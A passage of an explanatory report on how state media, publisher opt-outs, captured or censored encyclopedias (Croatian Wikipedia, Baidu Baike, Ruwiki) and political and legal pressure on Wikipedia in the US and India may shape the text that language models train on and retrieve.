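The count excludes private newspapers. The researchers write that state media's share of news would be more informative than its share of all pages, but they did not calculate it. Many private publishers have also opted out, so controlled outlets' share of all news has probably grown, by an unknown amount.

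The 93% figure also covers only the newest crawl, and developers can train on older ones. The study's country totals imply that independent outlets still supply about 41% of the English state media pages across all crawls. The loss should therefore matter most for recent events, which the older crawls cannot cover.

Another problem is that the researchers applied State Media Monitor's 2025 classification to every year. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the federal body over Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. As a result, about 9.2 million English pages going back to 2013 count as controlled, more than the 8.26 million from all of Russia's outlets. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, but from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%. Quoting the 93% as a measure of authoritarian propaganda therefore counts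 Voice of America as part of that propaganda.

### Languages with little other text

State media make up much more of the web in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of FineWeb's Uyghur pages and 7.8% of its Belarusian pages, but only 1.0% of its Russian pages and 0.2% of its Chinese pages, because Russian and Chinese have so much other text. In both Uyghur and Belarusian, about 60% of the state media pages come from outlets labelled as controlled.

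State media with a high share of a language's pages are not always government-controlled. They supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.4% of those in Scottish Gaelic, all from independent broadcasters. The "controlled" label also needs careful interpretation in Uyghur, because Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, has published in that language and would count as controlled under the 2025 labels.

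These figures combine all the crawls up to mid-2024, so they cannot show a trend, and opt-outs may have little to do with them. They do show that a publisher's withdrawal would do more damage in Uyghur, where the entire collection is about 166,000 pages, than in English, which has many other sources.

### Retrieval from state media

The researchers compared news outlets controlled by Russia and Ukraine. They found about 216,000 English-language articles from the Russian outlets and 4,000 from the Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets typically wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. A system that searched only these English articles would find the Russian account far more often.

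They then tested how such text affects a model's answers when the model retrieves it. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B) 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asked in the languages of the claimant countries and in English. For each question, the model had to choose which claimant the territory belongs to.

The researchers varied the language and source of the articles the models could read. The articles were either in English, and so aimed mainly at foreigners, or in the country's own language. They came either from one country's outlets, so that a question in Russian retrieved only Russian articles, or from a pool that included every claimant's outlets. The researchers also tested the models with Wikipedia articles and with no retrieval.

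One measure showed how much the answer depended on the language of the question. Let *a* be how often answers in the language of the country that controls the territory agree with Wikipedia, and *b* the average for the other claimants' languages. The measure is (*a* − *b*) / *b*, so agreement rates of 80% and 40% would give 100%. When each question drew on one country's English-language articles, the score exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R, meaning that answers in the controlling country's language agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often as answers in the other claimants' languages did on average. Articles in the country's own language had a weaker effect. The English articles may be more partisan, or models may adopt claims more readily from English text, but the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

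Pooling the claimants' outlets reduced this gap for every model and made answers more consistent across languages. It did not make them more accurate, which the researchers measured by whether the English answer agreed with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source, left it about the same in 6 and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8, but that comparison is close to circular, since a model that has just read Wikipedia should agree with it more often.

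The experiment is good evidence that models follow the sources they retrieve, even on questions as contested as these. It is weaker evidence about opt-outs, because the researchers never compared a pool that included independent outlets with one that had lost them. Real search engines also return private news and reference pages alongside state media, and the models tested date from 2024. Nobody has tested the effect on training by comparing a model trained on the archive from before the opt-outs with one trained on the archive from after them.

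### The dispute over withdrawal

Publishers have a strong financial reason to opt out. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles. Its complaint, quoted in The Signpost's *News and notes* (2024), accuses them of trying to "free-ride on The Times's massive investments in its journalism". Copyright Alliance (2026), a brief from a group of copyright owners, argues that a market for training licences already exists, so unpaid copying costs publishers sales. A Dow Jones executive told Deck that bot traffic is growing enormously while fewer human readers visit. If a newspaper can't pay its reporters, it will eventually have no new articles to add to any archive, even if its robots.txt file allows crawlers.

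OpenAI and Microsoft reply that models learn from the articles instead of reproducing them, which they say makes training fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times’ copyright case* (Richer, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supports OpenAI on training. The suit is now part of a larger case before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

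The argument against opting out is that other people depend on the same archives. Blocks meant to stop AI companies from taking articles can also stop the Internet Archive from preserving them. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news and relies on old articles from outlets that have closed.

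The Wikimedia Foundation has a stake on both sides, because Wikipedia's editors need published sources to cite and AI companies copy what the editors write. Its brief of October 29, 2026 supports neither party. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports the foundation's position that training was likely fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers likely was not. On this view, a chatbot that retrieves a Wikipedia article would have to follow the article's licence, which requires credit and the same open terms for reuse. The foundation opposes very strict limits on fair use because they would hold back tools that help open projects. But it also warns that blanket fair use "could lead to a more closed web" with fewer secondary sources, in a post quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in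 New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*. Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) similarly argues that a court should count what society loses when its sources of information weaken.

The fall in independent pages suggests that the foundation's warning has already partly come true. Those pages may not return, whichever side wins. If Stein rules that training is fair use, publishers can still block crawlers and will have more reason to. If he rules against OpenAI, the richest developers can buy licences, while those who build open models will depend even more on free text, including state media. The foundation's compromise would at least leave publishers with something to sell, since chatbots need fresh news to answer questions about current events.

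Soon after the Times sued, The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, pointed out that developers may train more on open sources such as Wikipedia if media companies defend their copyright aggressively. That would make control of the encyclopedia more valuable.

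## Captured and censored encyclopedias in Croatian and Chinese

Volunteers can usually undo one another's edits to Wikipedia, but from about 2011 to 2020 a small group of nationalist administrators controlled who could edit the Croatian-language edition. Researchers call this governance capture, in which a small group takes lasting control of a self-governing project's rules and positions of authority. China's government instead exerts control from outside, by blocking Wikipedia and censoring Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia.

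### What changed in the Croatian articles

The best-known change concerns Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration camp in Croatia. The camp's operators were the Ustasha, a fascist movement that governed the country as a Nazi puppet state. More than 83,000 people died there, mostly Serbs, Roma and Jews. Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, reported that administrators had recently removed the terms "concentration camp" and "extermination camp" from the Wikipedia article and begun calling Jasenovac a "labour camp". The Wikipedia article also cited a self-proclaimed archivist who put the number killed at 1,654.

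For a few months, Croatian Wikipedia's article on the Polish city of Gdansk stated that Poles had committed genocide against the German minority in 1939, before Germany invaded. Other pages labelled liberal and left-wing Croatians "left-wing extremists". Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* quotes a Wikimedia Foundation assessment that found "profound distortion of content in hundreds of articles". A model trained on these pages could learn the false claim about Gdansk and a milder name for a death camp.

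### How a few administrators took control

The editors of each language edition of Wikipedia write their own rules and choose their own officers. Administrators can block accounts, and bureaucrats can appoint or remove administrators. Checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which helps them catch one person posing as several. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 Wikipedia contributors and staff to find out how one group came to hold these offices.

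The edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time their leader was practically the only active bureaucrat, so newcomers could rise only through personal ties to the group. Another leading administrator then installed friends as administrators, along with two checkusers, the officers who are supposed to expose fake accounts. One of the checkusers later fabricated data to clear that administrator of wrongdoing. The group settled its positions in private chats on Discord and Telegram, then presented them on the site as a single view. It also used fake accounts to rig elections for administrators. According to a summary quoted by The Signpost (2024), these accounts gave "the appearance of grassroots support".

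The edition had few written rules that might have limited all this. In June 2021 its page on administrators still gave no procedure for removing one, and the edition had no policy on blocking. Administrators therefore blocked critics freely. One blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a policy against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted an editor's additions on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language or style. Many editors gave up, leaving fewer people to object.

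The Foundation and the volunteers with powers across all editions could have intervened, but they usually leave local disputes to local editors. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, dates the first complaints to around 2007. Editors took some of them to a "request for comment", a public discussion on a site that all the editions share, but for years this achieved little. In the Foundation's 2021 assessment, an anonymous outside expert called the process an "evident failure". The Foundation's head of trust and safety conceded to Smallbones that it had not adequately understood some of the risks.

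### Why the sister editions resisted

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, and each language has its own Wikipedia alongside an older Serbo-Croatian one. The Foundation's assessment partly blamed this division, which let editors sort themselves by political outlook. Kharazian and colleagues point out that the division can't be the whole explanation, since only one of the four editions was completely taken over. The table gives their figures for each edition, with monthly averages since 2016.

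| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Devices used to read it per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were probably not worth capturing. Both had smaller audiences, and the Serbo-Croatian one, which one interviewee called "a place for outcasts", attracted editors tired of nationalist quarrels.

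Serbian Wikipedia was as tempting a target as the Croatian edition, but its founders shared power early. One founder recalled making anyone who edited for a month an administrator and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. Another editor described the resulting group as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. Editors also wrote rules for electing and removing administrators. Only accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits could vote, which made sockpuppets harder to use. A local association, Wikimedia Serbia, brought outside attention that would have made a takeover easier to notice.

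Kharazian and colleagues conclude that a project is most at risk when it is worth capturing, limits its offices to a closed circle and relies on personal trust instead of written rules. This is plausible, but the Serbian edition was more open and had better rules and more editors, so a single comparison can't show which of these protected it. Granting powers after a month or two could also have let a determined group in. Most of the interviewees saw capture as a threat, and two former Croatian administrators who had key roles in the capture did not respond to the researchers.

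Serbian Wikipedia resisted a takeover, but The Signpost (2026) notes that the Foundation's assessment found it susceptible to nationalist bias and historical revisionism too. Serbian Wikipedia now has just 10 active administrators for more than 704,000 articles.

### How the capture ended

In November 2020, a request for comment led to the group's leader, an administrator with the username Kubura, being banned from all Wikimedia projects. One participant accused him of running an "army of socks". The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* credits the ban to the Foundation, but Smallbones's account shows that it came from the volunteers' discussion, seven months before the Foundation published its assessment. Other administrators lost their positions, and editors who had left began to return and rewrite articles. By July 2022 the new administrators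 had added basic rules on their own conduct, but the blocking policy was still a proposal that October.

The repairs did not change snapshots from the years of capture, which developers may still use. Croatian also has few speakers outside the region, one of the conditions under which Waight and colleagues expect an institution's text to have the most influence. These are reasons to suspect an effect on models, but neither the Foundation's assessment nor Kharazian and colleagues' study tested for one.

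### A blocked encyclopedia and a censored one

In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation investigated what it called "infiltration concerns" on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The Signpost (2021) reports that seven users lost access to all Wikimedia projects, 12 lost their administrator rights and another 12 received warnings. Press reports accused the banned administrators of promoting a pro-Beijing viewpoint and meddling in elections. Their user group called the bans an attack by the Foundation in collusion with outside authorities.

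China's block has probably done more to shape Chinese Wikipedia. China has blocked the whole Chinese-language edition since May 2015, and later extended the block to every language. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) cites an estimate that the 2015 block reduced the Chinese edition's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. After an earlier block, in 2005, even editors outside mainland China contributed less, because they had fewer readers to write for.

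Baidu Baike benefited from the block. By 2019 it had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, which made it attractive to developers who needed Chinese text. Its editors must register their real names, and Baidu reviews every edit before publishing it. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders and the military, editors may cite only government media. Some subjects have no page. When Yang and Roberts tried to create one on the June Fourth movement, the 1989 protests that ended in the Tiananmen Square massacre, the site returned an error.

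### Democracy in two sets of word embeddings

Yang and Roberts wanted to know whether software trained on one encyclopedia would treat politics differently from software trained on the other. They compared word embeddings that other researchers had already trained on each encyclopedia by the same method. These embeddings represent each word as a list of 300 numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists, so "purse" ends up close to "handbag" and far from "airplane".

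Yang and Roberts scored each word by its average similarity to a set of positive words minus its average similarity to a set of negative ones. They treated each list as an arrow and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two arrows. If "democracy" had an average similarity of 0.30 to the positive words and 0.20 to the negative ones, it would score 0.10. For each topic, they averaged the scores of several related words, subtracted Wikipedia's average from Baidu Baike's, and divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

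They did this with two sets of words. The first came from themes of Communist Party propaganda, with synonyms of stability and prosperity as the positive words and synonyms of chaos and decline as the negative ones. The second was a general dictionary of positive and negative words. In the table, a minus sign means that the topic has less favorable associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia.

| Topic | Propaganda words | General words |
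|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Figures whom the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| Figures whom the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Yang and Roberts call the pattern consistent across both sets of words, which is true for democracy and the Party. For freedom and protest, the pattern is clear only in the first set. Baidu Baike's text links these two terms with chaos and decline, but not with bad things in general.

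On the general words, the result for denounced figures is the opposite of what was expected. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about dissidents for their names to form strong associations. They checked 18 such people and found that two-thirds had more pages linking to them in Chinese Wikipedia than in Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia is far smaller. If they are right, removing a person from a corpus can leave a model with weak associations for that person's name rather than negative ones.

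### A headline classifier built on each encyclopedia

Developers often used ready-made embeddings as the first layer of other software, so Yang and Roberts built classifiers that labelled news headlines as positive or negative. They labelled 5,000 general headlines by hand for training, then tested the classifiers on about 12,600 headlines that contained their political words. They kept the training headlines and labels the same and changed only the embeddings.

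Overall accuracy hardly depended on the encyclopedia. Three types of classifier were right on 76% to 83% of the test headlines, and for each type the two versions were within about 1.3 percentage points of each other. But the two versions made different mistakes, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed. Classifiers built on Baidu Baike rated headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action more negatively, and headlines about figures the Party praises more positively.

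In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then president of Taiwan, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The simplest classifier labelled it negative with Baidu Baike's embeddings and positive with Wikipedia's, and the human label was positive. But for a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture, the classifier matched the human label of negative with Baidu Baike's embeddings and gave a positive label with Wikipedia's.

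The effect was smaller in the best classifier, a small neural network. For headlines about freedom, the gap between the two versions fell from 0.13 in the simplest classifier to 0.04 in the network. For elections, the network's gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the tests also showed no clear difference on surveillance or historical events.

Yang and Roberts could not separate the effect of censorship from the other differences between the two encyclopedias. Most people in mainland China can't easily edit Wikipedia, so its authors differ from Baidu Baike's and might well write differently about democracy even without a censor. This may not matter much to an encyclopedia's readers, since China's block on Wikipedia helped to divide the authors. But the study is weaker evidence about the effect of censorship than about the effect of choosing one encyclopedia over the other.

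This early result comes from systems much simpler than a chatbot. These word embeddings give a word the same numbers in every sentence, while a language model adjusts its representation of the word to the context, and post-training then changes how the model answers. Yang and Roberts expected larger models to inherit similar differences but did not test any. Waight and colleagues later shifted a language model's answers using news and general web pages, so their experiment doesn't show how much a censored encyclopedia would add.

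### Ruwiki, a Russian copy under Russian law

A third way to change an encyclopedia is to copy it and edit the copy. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki in June 2023 with articles from Russian Wikipedia, which Ruwiki's editors then altered to comply with Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.9 million articles with the originals between May and September 2023.

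Ruwiki's editors changed only 1.75% of the articles, and in nearly half of those they altered only formatting, references, images or other elements outside the text. But the changed articles accounted for 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, so the editors concentrated on widely read pages. They changed 77.5% of the pages linked to both Russia and Ukraine. About 44% of the changes concerned occupied territory, sanctions or the vocabulary of the war. For example, the editors replaced "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic" and removed words such as "invasion". Much of the remainder was routine, such as age labels on pages about adult films. The count excludes articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch.

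Trokhymovych and colleagues report that Medeyko has announced a plan to train language models on Ruwiki. They do not identify a model trained on it or measure any effect, so the plan is evidence only of an intention to influence AI.

Ruwiki's text could also reach developers who never choose it, because crawlers may collect it from the open web. When pages are nearly identical, Ai2 keeps the one crawled last, so it could keep Ruwiki's version of an article and discard the Wikipedia original.

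Ruwiki would also allow a better-controlled experiment than the one Yang and Roberts could run. Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia differ in size, authors and subjects, while Ruwiki and Russian Wikipedia began with the same text. A researcher could train one copy of a model on the articles that Ruwiki changed and another on the originals, then ask both about Donetsk. Snapshots of Croatian Wikipedia from before and after 2020 would allow a similar comparison, although several years of ordinary editing would also account for some of the differences.

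## Political and legal pressure on Wikipedia in the United States and India

English-language Wikipedia has hundreds of administrators and many more written rules than the Croatian edition had, so a small group of friends could not easily take it over. Outsiders who dislike its articles have often turned instead to the Wikimedia Foundation, which they can write to or sue. US officials have written to the Foundation since April 2025, often citing AI as one of their reasons. In India, a news agency sued, and a court made the Foundation take down a page.

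### Who decides what an article says

Volunteers decide what Wikipedia articles say, under rules that other volunteers wrote. The main rule is the neutral point of view policy, which requires editors to write "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". "Proportionately" means in proportion to the coverage in reliable published sources, a principle editors call due weight, so a neutral article need not give two political parties equal space. Britta Gustafson, who has edited since Wikipedia's first year, explains in Techdirt's *Wikipedia stories* that editors must be willing to cite a reliable source for nearly every sentence. When somebody disputes a claim, due weight gives editors a reason to look for better sources.

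Much then depends on which sources count as reliable. Since 2018 editors have kept a public list, called the perennial sources list, of the sources they argue about most. Its five categories run from "generally reliable" to "deprecated" and "blacklisted". Editors may still cite a low-rated source in some circumstances, and not everything from a high-rated outlet is usable. But Wikipedia's software warns anyone who tries to cite a deprecated source and blocks links to blacklisted ones.

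A single rating on this list can affect many articles. Suppose ten outlets cover a scandal, and six blame the minister while four blame her officials. An editor who trusts all ten would give the second view a good deal of space. If editors then rate three of those four outlets as generally unreliable, only one of the seven remaining sources supports that view, and the article may give it only a sentence. The same can happen in every other article that relied on those outlets, even though nobody discussed those articles. The real effect is less mechanical, because editors weigh the quality of sources and don't simply count them. Still, anyone who wants to change thousands of articles would do better to change one rating than to edit each article.

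Small groups make these decisions. Editors hold a public discussion, and an experienced volunteer then judges what consensus it reached. Lodewijk, a Dutch editor who researches online deliberation, writes in The Signpost (2026) that 150 participants counts as a meaningful turnout on English Wikipedia. A campaigner could in principle swing a decision with a few dozen allies, so editors forbid canvassing, or selectively inviting people who will take one side. Lodewijk also writes that communities can usually agree on an extra rule for a new problem but rarely manage to rewrite an old one.

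The Arbitration Committee, a panel of about 15 elected editors, handles the worst disputes. It rules on how editors behave, not on what articles should say, and can bar people from a subject or from the whole site.

The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers, raises money and answers lawsuits. Its safety team can ban users, as it did on Chinese Wikipedia in 2021, but the Foundation normally defers to the volunteers. Volunteers rate the reliability of news sources, so an official who asks the Foundation to rate Fox News more highly is asking for a decision it doesn't make.

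### Letters from Washington

Between April and October 2025, the Foundation received three formal requests from Republican officials, and a White House adviser complained publicly. The Wikipedian's *Wikipedia Got a Letter from the Government the Other Day* reprints the first letter with a rebuttal of each point. The second letter is from the House Oversight Committee (2025). Molly White (2025), a researcher and Wikipedia editor, reproduced the adviser's post. The third letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*.

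| Month | Who | What they requested | What they wrote about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Ed Martin, acting US attorney for the District of Columbia | Answers to 12 questions, with documents, by May 15 | Through AI, Wikipedia could "launder information on behalf of foreign actors" |
| August | James Comer and Nancy Mace, who chair a House committee and one of its subcommittees | Six sets of records by September 10 | Pro-Russian actors manipulate outlets "relied on for training AI chatbots" |
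| September | David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | Nothing formal | Wikipedia is "a trusted source for AI model training", which is "a huge problem" |
| October | Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee | Records on content, bias and arbitration by October 17 | "Every major large language model" has trained on Wikipedia |

Martin alleged foreign propaganda but gave no examples, and suggested that the Foundation might be breaking the conditions of its tax exemption as an educational charity. Charles Watkins, a nonprofit lawyer, told The Free Press that such investigations normally start with the Internal Revenue Service, and that one from a US attorney would be highly unusual unless the attorney suspected a crime.

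Two of Martin's questions concerned AI. He asked for the Foundation's contracts with AI companies. He also asked what happens when editors delete harmful text that third parties already hold, and how anyone limits the effect on training data. The Wikipedian replies that the second question is a matter for the AI companies. Only they can fix the problem, but it is real, because deleting text from Wikipedia does not change a model already trained on it.

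Comer and Mace wanted records on organised editing by foreign governments and by people at publicly funded universities. They also asked for the names, internet addresses and activity logs of editors the Arbitration Committee had dealt with. Their press release, the House Oversight Committee's *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (2025), adds that AI chatbots increasingly rely on the encyclopedia, but none of their six requests concerns AI. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus 'Bias' Complaints* (2025) objects that the First Amendment gives Congress no authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. The two chairs cited a House rule that lets their committee investigate "any matter" at "any time", but that rule doesn't settle whether the Constitution permits the investigation.

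Sacks wrote that "an army of left-wing activists" maintains Wikipedia's biographies and fights reasonable corrections. White answered that nobody forces AI companies to train on Wikipedia, so the obvious remedy was to stop. Avoiding Wikipedia would be harder than her answer suggests, because copies of its articles are all over the web. But as her answer also implies, the more direct way to influence a model is through its developer. The administration has tried this too, with an order on the AI that the government buys.

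Cruz asked how editors create content and how the Foundation deals with bias, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cruz Says Wikipedia Has ‘Left-Wing Bias’* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Cruz presses Wikipedia to address concerns ‘systemic bias’ is promoting left-wing ideology* reports that he also asked how editors rate sources and ban people. His claim about training is probably true, since it would be hard to keep all Wikipedia text out of a large model's training data. But he doesn't mention that Wikipedia may make up only a small share of that data.

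### What came of the letters

*US Congress probes, mayor whitewashed, AI stinks* (Smallbones, Bri and Kolbe, 2025) noted a few months later that Martin never won confirmation as US attorney. Six weeks after the House deadline, Mace's office told JNS that the Foundation was "engaging" with the committee but had not yet produced the requested documents (*Six weeks after deadline, House panel still awaits bias, Jew-hatred materials*).

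The Foundation answered Cruz with a statement about its safeguards and its commitment to editors' free expression. Its lawyer Jacob Rogers more bluntly attributed much of the letter to misunderstandings about how Wikipedia works, according to Futurism. He also pointed out that the Foundation did not have to hand anything over, because Cruz had sent a letter and not a subpoena (Brodkin, 2025, *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*). Neither congressional inquiry appears to have led to a subpoena or a public report.

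A letter with no legal force can still have an effect. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told The Free Press that anything on a US attorney's letterhead carries an implicit threat of prosecution. The Wikimedia Foundation has spent money responding to its critics in general. Legis1, a website that tracks lobbying, lists a four-person team working for it in Washington and a $150,000 filing for the second quarter of 2026. The Signpost reports that Bernadette Meehan, now the foundation's chief executive, has enlarged the team that protects volunteers and bought advertisements in Times Square.

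### Larry Sanger's proposals and his ban

Martin and Cruz both cited Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia in 2001, left the following year and has criticised it for most of the time since. In autumn 2025 he published "Nine Theses", a 37,000-word plan to reform the site. The first thesis in The Signpost's list is to end decisions by consensus, which Sanger calls "an institutional fiction" that hides dissent. The second is to allow several competing articles on the same subject, each written within an openly declared framework. He also proposes abolishing source blacklists, ending indefinite blocks and requiring the most powerful administrators to give their real names.

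The second thesis would probably matter most to AI developers. They now receive one article on a disputed subject, and editors have already negotiated its wording. Under Sanger's plan, they would receive several and have to choose among them or train on all of them.

The proposal about names is more divisive. Sanger argues that the public should know who controls such an influential source, and says 85% of the most influential accounts are anonymous. Gustafson replies that naming administrators would undermine intellectual freedom. Other editors point out that repressive governments have jailed Wikipedians whose identities became known.

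In June 2026, while editors were debating whether Sanger could set up an official group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, he shared a link to the debate with his roughly 90,000 followers on X. The volunteer who closed the resulting discussion found a "clear consensus" to ban him for canvassing and for not being there to build an encyclopedia, according to *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026). Many participants also believed that he was encouraging people to expose editors' identities. Some preferred to bar him only from certain subjects or discussions, but that did not win consensus.

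Sanger's post, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*, gave no instructions. He wrote that there were "lots opposed" and "also lots in favor", which is mild as canvassing goes. But Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator, had warned him about similar behaviour two months earlier, and 90,000 people is a very large audience for a process in which 150 participants is a lot. One administrator imposed the ban before the discussion had run for the required 72 hours, so others had to lift it and then impose it again. Randy Kryn, an editor who opposed the ban, argued that a reprimand and a short block would have been enough, and that colleagues were punishing Sanger for what they feared he might do.

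Sanger called the process a "kangaroo court". He writes in *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* that "a small clique of ideologically motivated bullies" has captured the site. As in the Croatian case, insiders removed a prominent critic. But Sanger's opponents, unlike the Croatian administrators, applied a written rule in a discussion that anyone could read. His proposals have also had little success through ordinary channels. Kryn, who defends him, says that the one he seriously tried to carry out, deleting the rule that lets editors ignore all other rules, was "roundly defeated".

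### The evidence of bias

Some of the critics' facts are undisputed. As Cruz wrote, editors rate CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable, and Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science. They give their top rating to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a left-leaning civil rights group, and have deprecated and blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Such ratings tend to favour one side's account of a political dispute, because Wikipedia's due weight policy tells editors to cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Whether that is bias depends on whether the sources are equally accurate, and Cruz offered no evidence on this. He also left out Heritage's leaked plan to reveal the identities of Wikipedia editors, which Gustafson mentions.

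Cruz's complaint about money is weaker. He objected to the Foundation's grants to groups such as Art+Feminism, which has left-wing aims. Rogers told Brodkin that the grants are meant to fill gaps where few people with expertise have contributed. A grant could tilt coverage by expanding some subjects and not others, but Cruz named no article that a grant had distorted.

The statistical evidence comes from *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a 2024 study by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado collected passages from English Wikipedia that mention any of 1,628 politically charged terms, such as the names of presidents, judges and members of Congress. He then used a language model to rate the sentiment and emotion of each passage. He found that passages about public figures on the right were, on average, somewhat more negative in tone than passages about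 those on the left, and he described the gap as mild to moderate. Anger and disgust appeared more often with the right, and joy with the left. He did not find the difference in sentiment for British members of parliament or American think tanks, and Cruz left out these exceptions when he quoted the findings.

Sentiment is an imperfect measure of bias. A sentence about a senator's conviction for fraud is negative, but it may be accurate and belong in the article. To show that editors treat the two sides unequally, a study would need to compare politicians with similar records, or compare the articles with the sources they cite. If most of the press writes more harshly about one party, editors who faithfully follow Wikipedia's due weight policy will reproduce that slant in its articles.

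Automated judgements of neutrality also have problems. *Seeing Like an AI*, a paper reviewed in The Signpost, tested whether older language models could spot edits that broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when models rewrote biased passages, 70% of the ordinary people who compared the results found them more neutral than the versions by Wikipedia's editors. These results do not refute Rozado, who measured sentiment rather than neutrality. The rewriting result gives critics some support, because editors can follow their own policy and still produce text that much of the public considers slanted.

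In his study, Rozado also examined embeddings from OpenAI and found some of the associations that he had found in Wikipedia. Wikipedia could have influenced OpenAI's models, but the associations don't show that it did, because OpenAI also trains on a great deal of other text about the same politicians. Harsh press coverage of a senator, for example, could have shaped both the Wikipedia article and the embeddings. Yang and Roberts, by contrast, knew which encyclopedia each set of embeddings came from when they compared Chinese encyclopedias. Isolating Wikipedia's contribution would require training two otherwise identical models, one of them without Wikipedia or its copies. The Senate committee's published text of Cruz's letter does not mention the embeddings, although they are the only part of the study that deals with his concern about AI.

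### Editing on Israel and Palestine

Martin, the House committee and Cruz were all partly concerned with the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported that at least 30 editors had worked together to introduce anti-Israel bias and antisemitic narratives. The news site Pirate Wires had made similar allegations. Politicians from both parties have raised the issue. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democratic congresswoman, and other members of Congress wrote to the Foundation about the ADL's findings (Office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, 2025). They too noted that language models use Wikipedia's content in their answers.

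Their letter attributes more than 1.5 million edits over a decade to about 30 editors. That is roughly 5,000 a year each, or 14 a day, which is a lot but feasible for a devoted volunteer. The total includes minor corrections as well as any biased edits, and it is not evidence that the editors coordinated. Showing coordination would require private messages or a pattern of joint action that shared opinions would not explain. The ADL is also a party to the dispute, because Wikipedia editors had rated it generally unreliable on this conflict in June 2024.

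The Arbitration Committee did find serious misconduct in this area, and in January 2025, three months before Martin wrote, it barred eight editors from the subject. Critics can fairly say that the volunteer panel took years to act. Advocates on both sides say the articles are biased, and outside groups have organised editing campaigns, so the misconduct is probably not confined to one side.

The Foundation generally responds to such complaints by saying that volunteers watch every change and usually remove vandalism within minutes. This is a reasonable description of crude vandalism on busy pages, though there are exceptions. In July 2026, after a disputed World Cup match, the article on the French referee falsely identified him as Jewish for up to eight hours, according to press reports that The Signpost cites. Quick reversal also does little against patient editors who follow the citation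 rules but choose their sources selectively.

### The Indian court case

ANI, India's largest television news agency, sued the Wikimedia Foundation for defamation in the Delhi High Court in July 2024 and asked for 20 million rupees, about $240,000. ANI objected to its English Wikipedia article, which reported accusations that the agency had served as a propaganda tool for the Indian government. In August a judge ordered the Foundation to identify the editors responsible. When the Foundation did not promptly comply, he warned that he could ask the government to block Wikipedia in India.

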